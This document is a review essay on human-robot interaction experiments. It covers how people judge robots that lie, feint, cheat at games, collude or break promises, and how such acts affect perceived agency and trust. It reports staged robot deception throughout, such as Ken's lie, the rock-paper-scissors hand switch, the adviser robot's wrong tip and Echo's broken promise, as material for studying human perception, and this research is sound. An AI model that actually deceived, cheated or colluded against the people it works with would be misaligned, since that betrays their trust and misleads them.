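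When the statement was false, 92% of readers said that Ken lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said that the human lied and 64% said that the robot did. That gap could easily be chance. Kneer reports it as barely significant, but the test treated the human figure as exact, and the regression on all the answers showed no reliable difference between human and robot. Blame did not differ detectably either. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation, so any leniency toward a lying robot in this situation is small.

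Readers distinguished lying from deceiving. Fewer than 20% said that Ken actually deceived the guest when his statement turned out to be true, although most still called it a lie. This matches Sætra's view that an attempt counts as deception only if it succeeds. It also means that answers to "Did the robot deceive you?" can't substitute for answers to "Did the robot lie to you?", or the reverse.

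Kneer concludes that people ascribe an intention to deceive equally to humans and robots. This holds for ordinary lies, but less well when the intended lie is accidentally true. The regression coefficients imply that when the statement was false, about 83% of readers ascribed the intention to the human and 85% to the robot. When it was accidentally true, the figures were about 97% and 78%. Kneer considers this difference unimportant because around 80% or more ascribed the intention in every version, but a gap of 19 points is not small, and it isn't clear why it appears only when the statement is accidentally true.

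These results are strong evidence about how people use the words "lie" and "intend" once they accept that a robot has thoughts, but much weaker evidence that people would see those thoughts in a robot's behaviour, because the story supplies them. Readers learn from the story that Ken knows the manager's habits and thinks she is in her office, so they have no reason to wonder whether Ken's staff-tracking software has crashed. Ullman and colleagues' viewers had only a video, and players in a live game have to decide for themselves whether the robot even saw their throw.

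Ken also gains nothing obvious from the lie, but the manager gets an undisturbed afternoon. Kneer describes the case as non-beneficial deception, but in Shim and Arkin's terms it is other-oriented, with a third party as the beneficiary. People might not blame a human and a robot equally for a lie that wins the liar a game.

Kneer's yes-or-no questions also don't distinguish readers who thought the robot really intended to deceive from those who were just going along with the story. Kneer replies, in effect, that this hardly matters in practice, because people's everyday ideas about minds determine how they judge and interact with robots. That seems right for predicting whether people will blame a robot in a similar story, but it is less convincing for predicting whether they will stay wary of a real robot afterwards, since someone who was just going along with the story may not.

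### Feints, rivals and the wish to win

Researchers can use feints in games to study perceived intention without having the robot break a rule. In *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, De Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues had 78 people play a chasing game in a four-metre square. A wheeled robot tried to knock over one of four towers while the player ran between them to capture them by holding down buttons. One version of the robot went straight for its targets. The other two sometimes hid their target or headed for the wrong tower before turning. One of these, the dynamic version, also sped up suddenly as it turned.

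Afterwards, players said how far they agreed that "The robot wanted to win", "I had fun" and "The robot did some feints". Those who had faced either feinting robot agreed more with all three than those who had faced the basic one. For "wanted to win", the paper gives p = .048 for the feinting robot without sudden acceleration and p = .055 for the dynamic robot, which had it, each compared with the basic robot. It concludes that only the first difference was significant. But the test statistic was larger for the dynamic robot (2.41 against 2.09), so the two p values appear to be swapped. Either way, both are so close to the threshold that it makes little sense to draw different conclusions from them.

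"The robot wanted to win" is a better item than "intentionality" because people know what it means. However, it asks about a desire, not about whether a particular move was deliberate. In a game, players could also agree with it just by repeating the rules, which gave the robot the job of knocking over a tower. The robot's skill could affect the answer as well, since a robot that keeps losing may look as if it isn't trying. Most players beat the basic robot, most lost to the dynamic one, and the remaining version won about half its games. De Oliveira and colleagues suspected that the basic game was too easy for some people, which might explain their lower ratings even if feints had no effect.

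Players noticed the feints. The version of the robot was more strongly associated with agreement that it feinted (0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with agreement that it wanted to win (0.24). So people can recognise a trick without greatly changing their view of what the robot wants, perhaps because they already assumed that it was playing to win.

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) asked more precisely what people thought a robot intended. Their 12 participants sat in front of two bottles and tried to grab whichever one a robot arm was reaching for before the arm got there. The arm moved predictably in two practice rounds, then made a deceptive movement. The researchers had developed a method for planning such movements, which assumes that an observer expects efficient motion and picks a path that makes the true target seem as unlikely as possible. They asked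 participants whether the arm had seemed to be heading for the other bottle. They then asked those who said yes whether this was intentional and whether the robot was reasoning about what they would think.

Seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. With so few people, the true share could be from about 28% to 85%. Three of the other five blamed the mechanics, and one of them explained that the arm "had to stretch". As in the Yale experiment, people gave a mechanical explanation when the movement could have had one.

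Participants also rated the robot before and after the trick. Its adversary rating rose and trust fell, and both changes remained significant after a correction for testing several ratings at once. Engagement also rose, but that increase was no longer significant after the correction. Its intelligence rating rose by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, which was not significant even without the correction (p = .11), although the paper's discussion lists it among the significant increases.

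The adversary rating probably measures how effective an opponent the robot seems to be, rather than how hostile it seems. Participants rated how good the robot was at being an adversary, and the score rose significantly even among those who thought the deception was accidental. Dragan and colleagues suggest that this was because an accidental feint still helps the robot win the game.

Their direct question about intention is the best in these studies, because it concerns one particular act that the participant has just described. However, the other two participants who called the deception unintentional thought that a programmer had created the movement by hand, so they believed that a person, rather than the robot, had meant to fool them. A single "Was it intentional?" puts them in the same group as those who blamed the arm. Separate questions about the robot's intention and the programmer's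 would record their view properly.

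## Why a cheating robot seems to have a mind

People easily see purpose in moving shapes, but Yasuda and colleagues point out that the impression fades once the shapes stop moving towards a goal. The impression seems to last longer when a robot cheats, since students in the original Yale experiment still described the robot as acting on purpose when they filled in a questionnaire after the game. Yasuda and colleagues consider three explanations. People may have an evolved ability to detect cheats, they may tend to blame bad outcomes on an agent, or they may look for a mental cause whenever someone breaks a social norm.

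### What each explanation assumes

When people cooperate, some may take the benefits without doing their part. Those who could spot such cheats would have had an advantage, so evolution may have produced a mental mechanism specialised for detecting them, called a cheater detector. If this mechanism responds to behaviour, whatever the cheat looks like, a robot can trigger it. Because only an agent can cheat, someone who detects cheating will then treat the robot as an agent. If this account is right, a robot will seem like an agent when it breaks a rule to its own advantage, but not when it breaks a rule at its own expense or takes an advantage that the rules allow.

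Much of the evidence for a detector comes from a card puzzle. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys, 2013) describes the standard version. Four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. Only the A and the 7 could break the rule, but just 10% or so of people pick exactly those two. People do much better when breaking the rule would be cheating. If anyone who takes a beer from the office fridge must put a coin in a jar, it is easier to see that you should check the colleague who took a beer and the one who paid nothing.

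*Adaptive Memory*, which reviews some of this evidence, adds that the proposed detector seems to respond strongly to intentional cheating and less to accidental cheating. This would help people catch cheats, but if they have to judge an act intentional before the detector responds, the detector can't explain why they judged it intentional. To explain that judgment, it would have to respond to cruder signs, such as a broken rule and a gain for whoever broke it.

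The evidence from memory studies is mixed. People remember cheats well when they expect cooperation. But *Trustworthy Tricksters* describes games in which cooperation was very rare, and people remembered the trustworthy players particularly well. This suggests that people notice whatever breaks their expectations, including cheating when they expect cooperation.

The second explanation is that people tend to see an agent behind bad outcomes, which requires neither a broken rule nor a benefit to the robot. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, Morewedge (2009) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People more often believed that their partner was a human rather than a computer when the offer was unusually mean than when it was unusually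 generous, even when the human partners had no money at stake. In later experiments, people were most likely to think that another participant had influenced a gamble when they lost, although wins and losses were equally likely. Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen* gives Morewedge's example of someone who loses an important file and believes that the computer is out to get them.

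This explanation applies to the robot only if players who lose a round look for an agent to blame and find one in the robot. An ordinary defeat can't be enough, because players in these experiments also lose fair rounds, even in the control groups. The explanation probably needs something worse, such as the robot taking away a win.

The tendency may begin in infancy. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, showed 40 six-month-olds a puppet horse struggling to open a box. Half the infants saw a mechanical claw help lift the lid, and half saw it push the lid shut. The claw then repeatedly grasped one of two toys before switching to the other. Infants look longer when a human hand switches goals like this, but not usually when a claw does. Those who had seen the claw shut the box looked longer when it switched, as they would with a hand, while those who had seen it help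 did not. The claw gained nothing by shutting the box, so an ability to detect self-serving cheats wouldn't explain this result. However, Hamlin and Baron started with 32 infants and added eight after finding only a marginal difference between the groups, which makes a chance result more likely.

A bad outcome can't fully explain the results of the robot experiments. In the Yale experiment, both kinds of cheating gave the robot a false win, but students saw more agency in the robot that moved its hand than in the one that only announced a false result. Van der Woerdt and Haselager also found, in *When robots appear to have a mind* (2019), that people attribute more agency to a robot when it seems to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability.

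The third explanation is that breaking a norm reveals more about someone's mind than following it does. Uttich and Lombrozo (2010), in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions*, give the example of an academic gown. A speaker who wears one at a graduation reveals little about their tastes, because the occasion calls for it. Someone who wears one in a café probably has a personal reason strong enough to outweigh the usual reasons not to.

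Uttich and Lombrozo tested this on 300 students, using variants of Knobe's story about the company chairman. In one pair of stories, the chairman's new program had a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm always happened. The only difference was the industry standard, which allowed a risk of up to 45% in one story but only 5% in the other. Students were more willing to say that he harmed the environment intentionally when he had broken the standard. The pattern was similar for a morally unimportant norm about whether a product should be darker or lighter than blue. Across all the stories, the published statistics imply a fairly modest difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, people may rate a cheating robot as more intentional because a broken rule is good evidence of a motive, even if they don't disapprove of the cheating.

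The argument applies to robots only if people think a robot has reasons for following norms. In *Beyond Programming*, McCurry, Harrison and colleagues (2019) made videos of a humanoid robot, DRC-HUBO, following norms and breaking them. They tested whether viewers would attribute more mental states to the robot when it broke norms, as they do with people. Viewers attributed at least as many mental states to it when it followed norms, and perhaps more. Yasuda and colleagues cite this work in support of the norm explanation without mentioning that the result counts against that explanation.

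People may expect different things of machines than of other people. Putting a can in the recycling bin is ordinary for a person, but a robot that does it may seem to understand what the bin is for. If the robot drops the can on the floor, people may think it just has a weak grip.

### Changing a hand to win, lose or tie

In *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans* (2015), Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues had a robot change its gesture in four ways during rock-paper-scissors. To show how each change affected the person's score, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

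| What the robot did | Person's score before | Person's score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated to win | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Cheated to tie from a losing position | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cheated to tie from a winning position | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Cheated to lose | −1 | 1 | +2 |

Yasuda and colleagues report that cheating to win made the robot seem most like an agent, both at the time and later. In a project report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced on Grantome, the Yale team adds that people did not attribute any agency to a robot that deliberately lost by changing a winning hand. The team took this as evidence that people have a specialised detector for cheating, rather than just responding to any movement that changes the result.

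The result counts against the simplest version of the norm explanation, since all four changes broke the same rule. Cheating to lose arguably broke a second norm, because players should try to win. The norm explanation could still hold if people look for a motive only when breaking the rule has an obvious point, and otherwise assume a fault. But then their judgments would depend mostly on the robot's gain, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from the cheater detector.

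Whatever the results across these four cheats, we couldn't tell whether people were responding to the robot's gain or to their own loss, because in this game the two always go together. A cheater detector should respond to the first two cheats in the table because the robot benefits, but so should a tendency to blame someone for bad outcomes, because the person suffers.

Both explanations have some trouble with the second cheat, which turned the person's win into a tie. It saved the robot from defeat, but the robot seemed less like an agent than when it cheated to win. Perhaps people reacted to losing one point as they did to losing two, but less strongly. Or they may care more about the final result than about the change. Only cheating to win left the person with a defeat, and Morewedge found that people suspected an outside agent more after bad outcomes than after neutral ones. The detector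 could work similarly if people count only a win as a benefit to the robot.

Researchers could test this by having the robot cheat to turn a tie into a win. The person would again end up one point worse off, but this time they would lose. If the final result matters most, the robot should seem about as much like an agent as it does after the two-point cheat. If the size of the change matters most, the effect should be closer to that of the other one-point cheat.

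A simpler explanation needs no specialised cheater detector. A player who sees the robot switch to a winning hand can infer that it wants to win, just as they would infer that someone running after a bus wants to catch it. A switch to a tie is weaker evidence of that goal, and a switch to a losing hand is evidence against it. This explanation predicts the main result as well as a cheater detector does.

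Petisca, Paiva and Esteves (2020) make a broader claim in *Perceptions of people's dishonesty towards robots*, writing that "studies" have found people don't mind when a robot cheats in their favour. The only study they cite for this is the experiment by Litoiu and colleagues. Petisca's later work repeats the claim.

Seeing a robot as an agent is different from minding what it does. A player who blames a faulty motor for an undeserved win may not see the robot as an agent, but may still be annoyed that it spoiled the game. Players may also be less likely to notice a cheat that helps them, and they can't mind something they haven't noticed. Petisca and colleagues mention an experiment by Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck in which people were less inclined to help a robot after it had bribed them, so people don't always welcome an undeserved benefit. Litoiu and colleagues' experiment supports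 the narrower claim that a robot seems less like an agent when it cheats in the person's favour than when it cheats to beat them.

### Cheating compared with swearing and insults

Yasuda and colleagues tested the norm explanation by comparing cheating with other bad behaviour. If breaking any social norm makes a robot seem to have a mind, cursing and insults should too. The table shows how each group of 20 players reacted to the robot's two cheats, curses, insults or hand stretches.

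| | Cheating | Swearing | Insulting | Stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players who showed emotion the first time | 18 | 18 | 19 | 4 |
| Average share of a player's words spoken in the two rounds | 35.5% | 10.1% | 15.1% | 6.5% |

The counts in the first row follow from the published test statistics. Almost everyone reacted to the first cheat, curse or insult, so cheating didn't affect notably more people than the other two. The second time, cheating drew somewhat more emotion than cursing or insults, but the difference wasn't significant.

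Cheating stands out more in how much people talked. The figure for stretching is about what it would be if players talked evenly throughout the game. Players did a significantly larger share of their talking after the robot cheated than after it swore (p = .011), but the difference between cheating and insults narrowly missed significance (p = .061). The published figures are compatible with anything from almost no difference between cheating and insults to one of about 40 percentage points. The range is wide partly because players varied so much. In the cheating group, the standard deviation was 36 points, about as large as the average.

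Word counts mainly measure engagement, so the answers players wrote after the game are better evidence of whether they saw a mind in the robot. Players were more likely to describe the robot as an agent if it had cheated than if it had stretched (p = .003), and more likely to attribute beliefs, intentions or desires to it. Swearing and insults did not significantly increase these responses compared with stretching. Yasuda and colleagues concluded that only cheating had a lasting effect, and that there is "something particular about cheating" beyond breaking a norm.

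But cheating didn't differ significantly from swearing or insults either, so the experiment doesn't show that their effects were different. If cheating raised perceived agency a lot and swearing raised it a bit less, an experiment of this size could easily find a significant result for cheating and not for swearing.

It is possible to work out roughly how large the differences were. Only two sets of numbers fit the published statistics on perceived agency:

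| Players out of 20 who described the robot as an agent | Cheating | Swearing and insulting (order unknown) | Stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 15 | 10 and 7 | 4 |
| Second possibility | 16 | 13 and 10 | 5 |

These two possibilities point to different conclusions. Combining the swearing and insulting groups into a single rudeness group makes this easier to see, though researchers would normally plan such a comparison in advance. With the first set of numbers, cheating differs clearly from rudeness (p = .02), but rudeness does not differ clearly from stretching (p = .09), which would suggest that cheating is special. With the second set, rudeness differs clearly from stretching (p = .02), but cheating does not differ clearly from rudeness (p = .09). That would support the idea that breaking any norm makes a robot seem more like an agent.

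The experiment also had little chance of detecting a moderate difference. After correction for six comparisons, cheating would have needed a lead of nine players out of 20 over swearing to reach significance. Yasuda and colleagues found no support for the norm explanation, but acknowledge that all three kinds of bad behaviour led to more attributions of agency and intention than stretching did.

Even a clear difference between cheating and rudeness would be hard to interpret. The robot conceded the round when it swore or insulted the player, but when it cheated, it turned the player's win into a defeat. With the same scoring as before, the two cheats lowered each player's score by four points over the game, while swearing and insults did not affect it. If cheating did make the robot seem more like an agent, the reason could be that it broke the rules, that it benefited the robot or that it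 hurt the player.

The swearing and insults may also have been a weak test of the norm explanation. As Yasuda and colleagues note, the robot used the same curse or insult both times, which could have made it seem more robotic. The cheat was less repetitive because it depended on the player's throw. Players often found the rudeness funny, so they may have taken it as a joke by whoever programmed the robot. That might also explain why the written answers showed no significant difference in how often people described the robot as having emotions, even though one version swore when it lost.

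One result weakly suggests that rudeness affected how players saw the robot's mind. They rated the insulting robot as more knowledgeable than the stretching one, although the difference was only just significant (p = .049). Yasuda and colleagues suggest that the robot may have seemed to know more about the game because it criticised the players' skill.

### Separating gain, loss and rule-breaking

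A better test would need a game in which the robot can gain without the player losing. A bank could award points to the robot and the player separately. The robot could then change its hand to earn a point without taking one from the player, or to cancel the player's point without earning one itself. In another version, the rules could let the robot change its hand once every ten rounds, so it could take away a win without cheating.

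The three explanations make different predictions about when the robot should seem more like an agent.

| What the robot's change of hand does | Cheater detector | Blame for bad outcomes | Broken norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule, robot gains, player loses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks a rule, robot gains, player loses nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Breaks a rule, robot gains nothing, player loses | No | Yes | Yes |
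| Breaks a rule, neither score changes | No | No | Yes |
| Follows the rules, robot gains, player loses | No | Yes | No |

The second and third rows would be the most useful for separating a cheater detector from a tendency to blame someone for bad outcomes. The last row would help test the simpler idea that people infer what the robot wants from what it does. A robot that saves its permitted change for a round it is about to lose seems to want to win, even though it hasn't cheated. If people saw it as much an agent as the cheating robot, there would be little need to propose a specialised cheater detector.

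The second row would work only if players believed the robot's points mattered, since a robot has no use for them. The experimenters could tell players that the points decide whether the robot reaches the next round of a tournament. They would need to say this in every condition, so that the story couldn't explain any difference between conditions.

The robot should make the same movement in every condition. Players should first describe what happened, so that the researchers can tell who noticed the change. Each player should see only one kind of bad behaviour. Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Social Norm Violations*, had a robot break several norms during a competitive scavenger hunt, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

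The experiment would also need more people. Suppose 75% of players described a cheating robot as an agent and 50% said the same of a swearing one, a difference consistent with Yasuda and colleagues' results. Researchers would need about 58 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, nearly three times as many as in the original experiment. They would need even more if they corrected for multiple comparisons.

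## What cheating does to trust

Researchers distinguish performance trust, or confidence that a robot is reliable and capable, from moral trust, or confidence that it is honest, well-meaning and ethical. Someone who loses at rock-paper-scissors because a robot switched from rock to scissors after seeing paper might still trust it to sort laundry, but not to keep score. Behavior is separate from both kinds of trust, since people can follow a robot's advice or lend it money while doubting its abilities or its morals.

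### Measuring trust with ratings and with money

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire by Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle, measures the two kinds of trust separately. People rate a robot on 16 words and phrases, which the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists in four groups.

| Kind of trust | Group | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
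| Performance | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |

In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested a four-dimension measure of trust on 798 people, using robots whose behaviour got better or worse on one of the dimensions. The changes in trust fitted two dimensions best, performance and moral. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how the measure grew to five dimensions, with moral trust divided into ethical, transparent and benevolent. This division is useful for studying cheating because a robot that cheats in someone's favour could seem both benevolent and unethical.

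A single "trustworthy" item can't separate performance trust from moral trust. A robot that scores 6 out of 7 for performance trust and 2 for moral trust has the same average as one that scores 4 for both, even though people trust the first robot's skill far more than its morals. People who see only the word "trustworthy" have to decide which kind of trust it means, and the researcher doesn't learn which they chose. The Battleship viewers' trustworthiness score combined that word with fairness and honesty, so it mostly reflects moral trust.

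The MDMT also has weaknesses. A player could reasonably rate a robot that switches its hand in full view as candid but unprincipled, and those ratings would partly cancel out in the moral trust score. Some people decline to rate a robot's morals. According to the reviewers at the HRI Scale Database, the publication that introduced the measure reported no test of validity, such as whether the scores predict what people do.

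People's behavior toward a robot can differ from how they rate it. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, gave 44 people $50 each for a game in which they lent between $1 and $13 a round to a partner, either a human or a NAO robot. The partner collected boxes in a virtual maze to turn the loan into earnings, then decided how much to send back. In the third and fourth rounds, the partner returned too little. With some participants, it had run into buildings and missed boxes. With others, it ran well but sent back less than it had promised, or collected mainly red boxes, whose earnings it couldn't share. The partner returned the same amount in every case.

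People rated the partner's ability lowest when it had run badly. But their ratings of its benevolence and integrity fell whatever the reason for the poor return, so a clumsy partner apparently seemed less honest too. Lending also fell, and Alarcon and colleagues found no detectable difference between the three reasons in either these ratings or lending. After the bad rounds, people lent more to the robot than to the human, although they didn't rate it as more trustworthy.

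This is a reason not to infer moral trust from behaviour, or behaviour from moral trust, but the experiment was too small to settle much. The 44 participants were divided among six groups, about seven in each. The robot also sat on a desk near the participant while the human was in another room, so the extra lending could be due to the robot's presence.

### The adviser and the dealer

Heimann Saadon and colleagues staged a betrayal by two robots that looked like desk lamps and couldn't speak. Each of the 48 participants bet chocolate coins on finding the ace among three shuffled cards on a tablet. One robot, the dealer, appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. The other, the adviser, pressed one of three buttons to recommend a card. The researchers told participants that they could ignore the advice, but only one person in each group ever went against it, so trust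 as measured by behaviour was nearly as high as it could be.

The robot adviser gave correct advice for nine rounds. When a participant won, it bounced cheerfully and the robot dealer sank down. The tenth round was double or nothing. Half the participants got correct advice again. The other 24 got a wrong tip that cost them all their winnings, and then the two robots turned towards each other and made the cheerful gesture together.

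Heimann Saadon and colleagues didn't ask directly about collusion, to avoid suggesting it. In interviews, 18 of the 24 people who got the wrong tip talked about what the robots had intended. Sixteen thought the adviser had worked with the dealer to deceive them, and the other two thought the adviser had made a mistake. "It was their plan all along," one participant said. Nobody in the group that won brought up the robots' intentions. Of the people who talked about robots in general, 15 of 20 were negative after the wrong tip, compared with 1 of 22 in the winning group.

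The questionnaire results followed the same pattern. Participants who got the wrong tip placed circles representing the two robots closer together, rated the adviser as less warm and less competent, and expressed more negative attitudes to robots in general. The table shows each difference as a t statistic (the difference between the groups divided by its standard error). The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

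| Measure | t(46) | Reported p | Two-sided p | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the two robots | 1.9 | .05 | .06 | 0.5 |
| Adviser's warmth | 1.8 | .05 | .08 | 0.5 |
| Adviser's competence | 2.23 | .02 | .03 | 0.6 |
| Negative attitude to interacting with robots | 3.7 | < .001 | < .001 | 1.1 |
| Negative attitude to robots' social influence | 3.6 | < .001 | < .001 | 1.0 |
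| Negative attitude to emotions in interactions with robots | 2.1 | .03 | .04 | 0.6 |

The reported p values for closeness and warmth don't match a two-sided test, which would show neither difference to be significant at the .05 level. They don't match one-sided tests either, which would give about .03 and .04. The closeness rating was the only questionnaire measure of whether the robots seemed to be working together, so the evidence that participants perceived a plot comes from the interviews. That evidence is strong, because participants raised the idea themselves and only in one group. The two largest differences in attitude would remain significant after a correction for testing six measures.

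The wrong tip seems to have affected opinions of robots in general more than opinions of the adviser, which is odd. With 24 people in a group, this could be chance. The adviser's nine good tips might also have softened its ratings. Some of the difference between the groups may have come from the group that won, where one member expected to trust robots "a little bit more" after the game. Heimann Saadon and colleagues had balanced the groups a few days earlier using a different attitude questionnaire, but they gave this one only after the game, so they can't say how much attitudes worsened in one group and how much they improved in the other.

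The bigger difficulty is that only one group got bad advice, lost everything and watched the robots celebrate, and any of these could make someone think worse of robots. The celebration probably did most to suggest a plot, since an adviser that had made an honest mistake should have sunk down in disappointment, as it did when a participant ignored its advice and lost. An experiment could test this by having the adviser give the same wrong tip and then sink down. If attitudes to robots fell just as far, the loss or the bad advice would explain the drop, and people's belief in a plot would matter less than it seems. Giving a wrong tip in a round worth one coin would show how much the size of the loss matters.

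The adviser's lower competence rating contrasts with the Battleship experiment, where cheating made the robot seem more intelligent. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest that participants felt too betrayed to see anything good in the robot. A simpler explanation is that the robots had different jobs. Cheating helped the Battleship robot win, but an adviser is supposed to give good advice, so a wrong tip makes it seem less competent whether it was lying or confused.

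People felt cheated, and one used that word. By a strict definition the adviser didn't cheat, because no rule required its advice to be right. It also gained nothing, since the coins went to the dealer. The wrong tip came in the last round, so nobody could act on their distrust, and there was no trust questionnaire. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about trust, though it is good evidence that people can perceive two lamps as conspiring.

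### Harming a partner by mistake or on purpose

To find out whether a robot's motives affect trust, researchers need to hold the damage constant. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) describes an online game designed for this. A person and a robot search an area for hidden targets. They are supposed to collect only gold stars, which earn the team 100 points, but the robot sometimes picks something else.

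| Target | Team's score | Robot's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 |

One version of the robot picks red circles, which looks incompetent, and the other picks pink triangles, which looks selfish. After each round, before seeing how many points the robot scored, the person decides whether to add them to the team's total. This decision is a behavioural measure of trust. Trust can also be measured with questionnaire ratings.

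The robot's gain can vary here while the loss stays the same, unlike in rock-paper-scissors. A player who cares only about the team's score has no reason to treat the two robots differently, so if more people refuse the selfish robot's points, its motive must matter to them. The contrast could still fail if players think a robot has no use for points or can't tell pink from gold.

Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette (2022), in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, reported that preliminary results from about 100 online players showed a significant effect of the moral violation on trust, but gave no figures. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, found that integrity violations damaged moral trust more than performance violations did, but that the two did not differ in their effect on performance trust. Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025), in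 *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, also found that moral violations did more harm to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. A single trust score would have obscured this, because a difference on half the items would look small overall.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) held even more constant in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, changing only the explanation. Forty-four students followed a guide, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, through two virtual military missions. The guide was supposed to steer them around explosives, but in each mission one went off harmlessly a few metres ahead. After one explosion, the guide said its sensor had been too weak to detect the device. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the student to danger. Students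 rated the guide from 1 to 5 before and after hearing the explanation.

| Rating | Before "error" | After "error" | Before "choice" | After "choice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Kox and colleagues found that the guide's benevolence and integrity ratings recovered almost completely once students believed the explosion was a mistake. When students learned it was a choice, the benevolence rating fell further. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot.

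Kox and colleagues point out that the error explanation was close to an apology, since it included the words "I failed to advise you correctly". This could account for some of the recovery. The lack of an apology can't easily account for the fall after the choice explanation, because the guide hadn't apologised before the earlier rating either. Trust most likely fell because students had learned something about the guide's priorities. The guide put the mission first, and a robot that accepts a risk to someone for its own benefit might lose even more trust.

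If this result also holds for games, it is the best evidence that the choice between "cheat" and "malfunction" matters for moral trust. Ability ratings rose after both explanations, so it would have been hard to tell from them what the students had concluded.

Two other experiments are harder to interpret because people could have lost either kind of trust. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues report in *Trust in deceptive robots* that Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb (2017) found that trust fell notably when a robot wouldn't admit its faults and tried to blame a human. Such a robot has both failed at something and lied about it. The person it blames also knows that the accusation is false, so they are unlikely to be deceived. Comparing this robot with one that makes the same mistake and admits it would show how the lie itself affects trust.

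In the other experiment, by Rossi and Rossi (2023), a robot gave wrong suggestions during a memory card game. According to Esposito and colleagues, people became unwilling to accept later suggestions, thought the robot less reliable and had less faith that it could succeed. So performance trust and willingness to follow advice fell together. But anyone who wants to find matching cards should ignore a bad adviser, whether it is lying or has a poor memory. The refusals therefore show that people learned from experience, but not whether they felt tricked.

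### Whether the player can see the robot's move

People can also suspect a robot of cheating without catching it. *Robots Playing Fair* (Biswas and Murray, 2025) compared playing rock-paper-scissors against Pepper, a humanoid robot, with playing it against Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The 71 participants trusted Pepper significantly more, and winning or losing had no significant effect on trust. Biswas and Murray conclude that having a body fosters trust, and that Pepper's physical actions and cues made the game seem fairer.

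A body may matter here mainly because it lets the player check the result. A voice assistant has no hand to show, so the player has to take its word that it didn't wait to hear their throw before choosing its own. Showing Alexa's throw on a screen at the same moment as the player's would let the player check it without a body. If trust then rose to Pepper's level, Pepper's advantage came from its visible throw rather than from having a body.

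In the Yale experiment the moving hand had the opposite effect, because it made the cheating obvious. Both results make sense if players treat the hand as evidence, which reassures them when the robot plays fair and exposes the robot when it cheats. A cheating robot would be trusted more if it hid its throws, although players might then suspect it even when it played fair.

### Repairing trust after the person finds out

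Once someone knows that a robot has wronged them, the robot can apologise, deny responsibility or give its reasons. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don’t Believe You*, compared apologies with denials. Eighty-two people played a shooting game on tablets against a NAO robot called Echo. Both sides occasionally received a power-up, which they could use to score extra points or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant's spaceship. It then froze it, and either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

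In the next round the participant received a power-up. Freezing Echo earned the participant about 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the other option. The table shows how many took this revenge and how people later rated Echo on a scale from 1 to 7. The two values marked "about" follow from the published averages.

| What Echo said | Froze Echo | Trust in Echo | "Echo lied to me" |
|---|---|---|---|
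| Wrong button, then apologised | 3 of 21 | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| Wrong button, then denied it | 6 of 21 | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Celebrated, then apologised | 6 of 20 | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Celebrated, then denied it | 12 of 20 | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

Echo got the highest trust rating when it blamed a mistake and apologised. But the group that took the most revenge gave it the second-highest, about 3.2. Sebo and colleagues suggest that freezing Echo was a gut reaction, while people filled in the questionnaire after they had calmed down. Perhaps getting even also helped them to let it go, although across all the groups, those who froze Echo at the first chance trusted it less (2.70 against 3.27). The second-highest rating doesn't differ significantly from the others, so the mismatch may partly be noise. Either way, revenge is a poor guide to how people rate their trust. By the participants' next power-up,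 celebrating no longer made a significant difference to how many froze Echo.

The last column shows a drawback of honest apologies. Echo seemed most like a liar when it celebrated and then admitted, in effect, that it had broken its promise. The admission removed any doubt about what had happened. When Echo flatly denied pressing the button, some people may have wondered whether it had malfunctioned.

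Twenty participants felt that they had made Echo a promise in return. Echo had already broken its own promise, but 18 of these 20 never froze it, compared with 32 of the other 62 participants. They also trusted it more. Sebo and colleagues think they may just be trusting people, which seems likely, since nobody assigned them to make promises.

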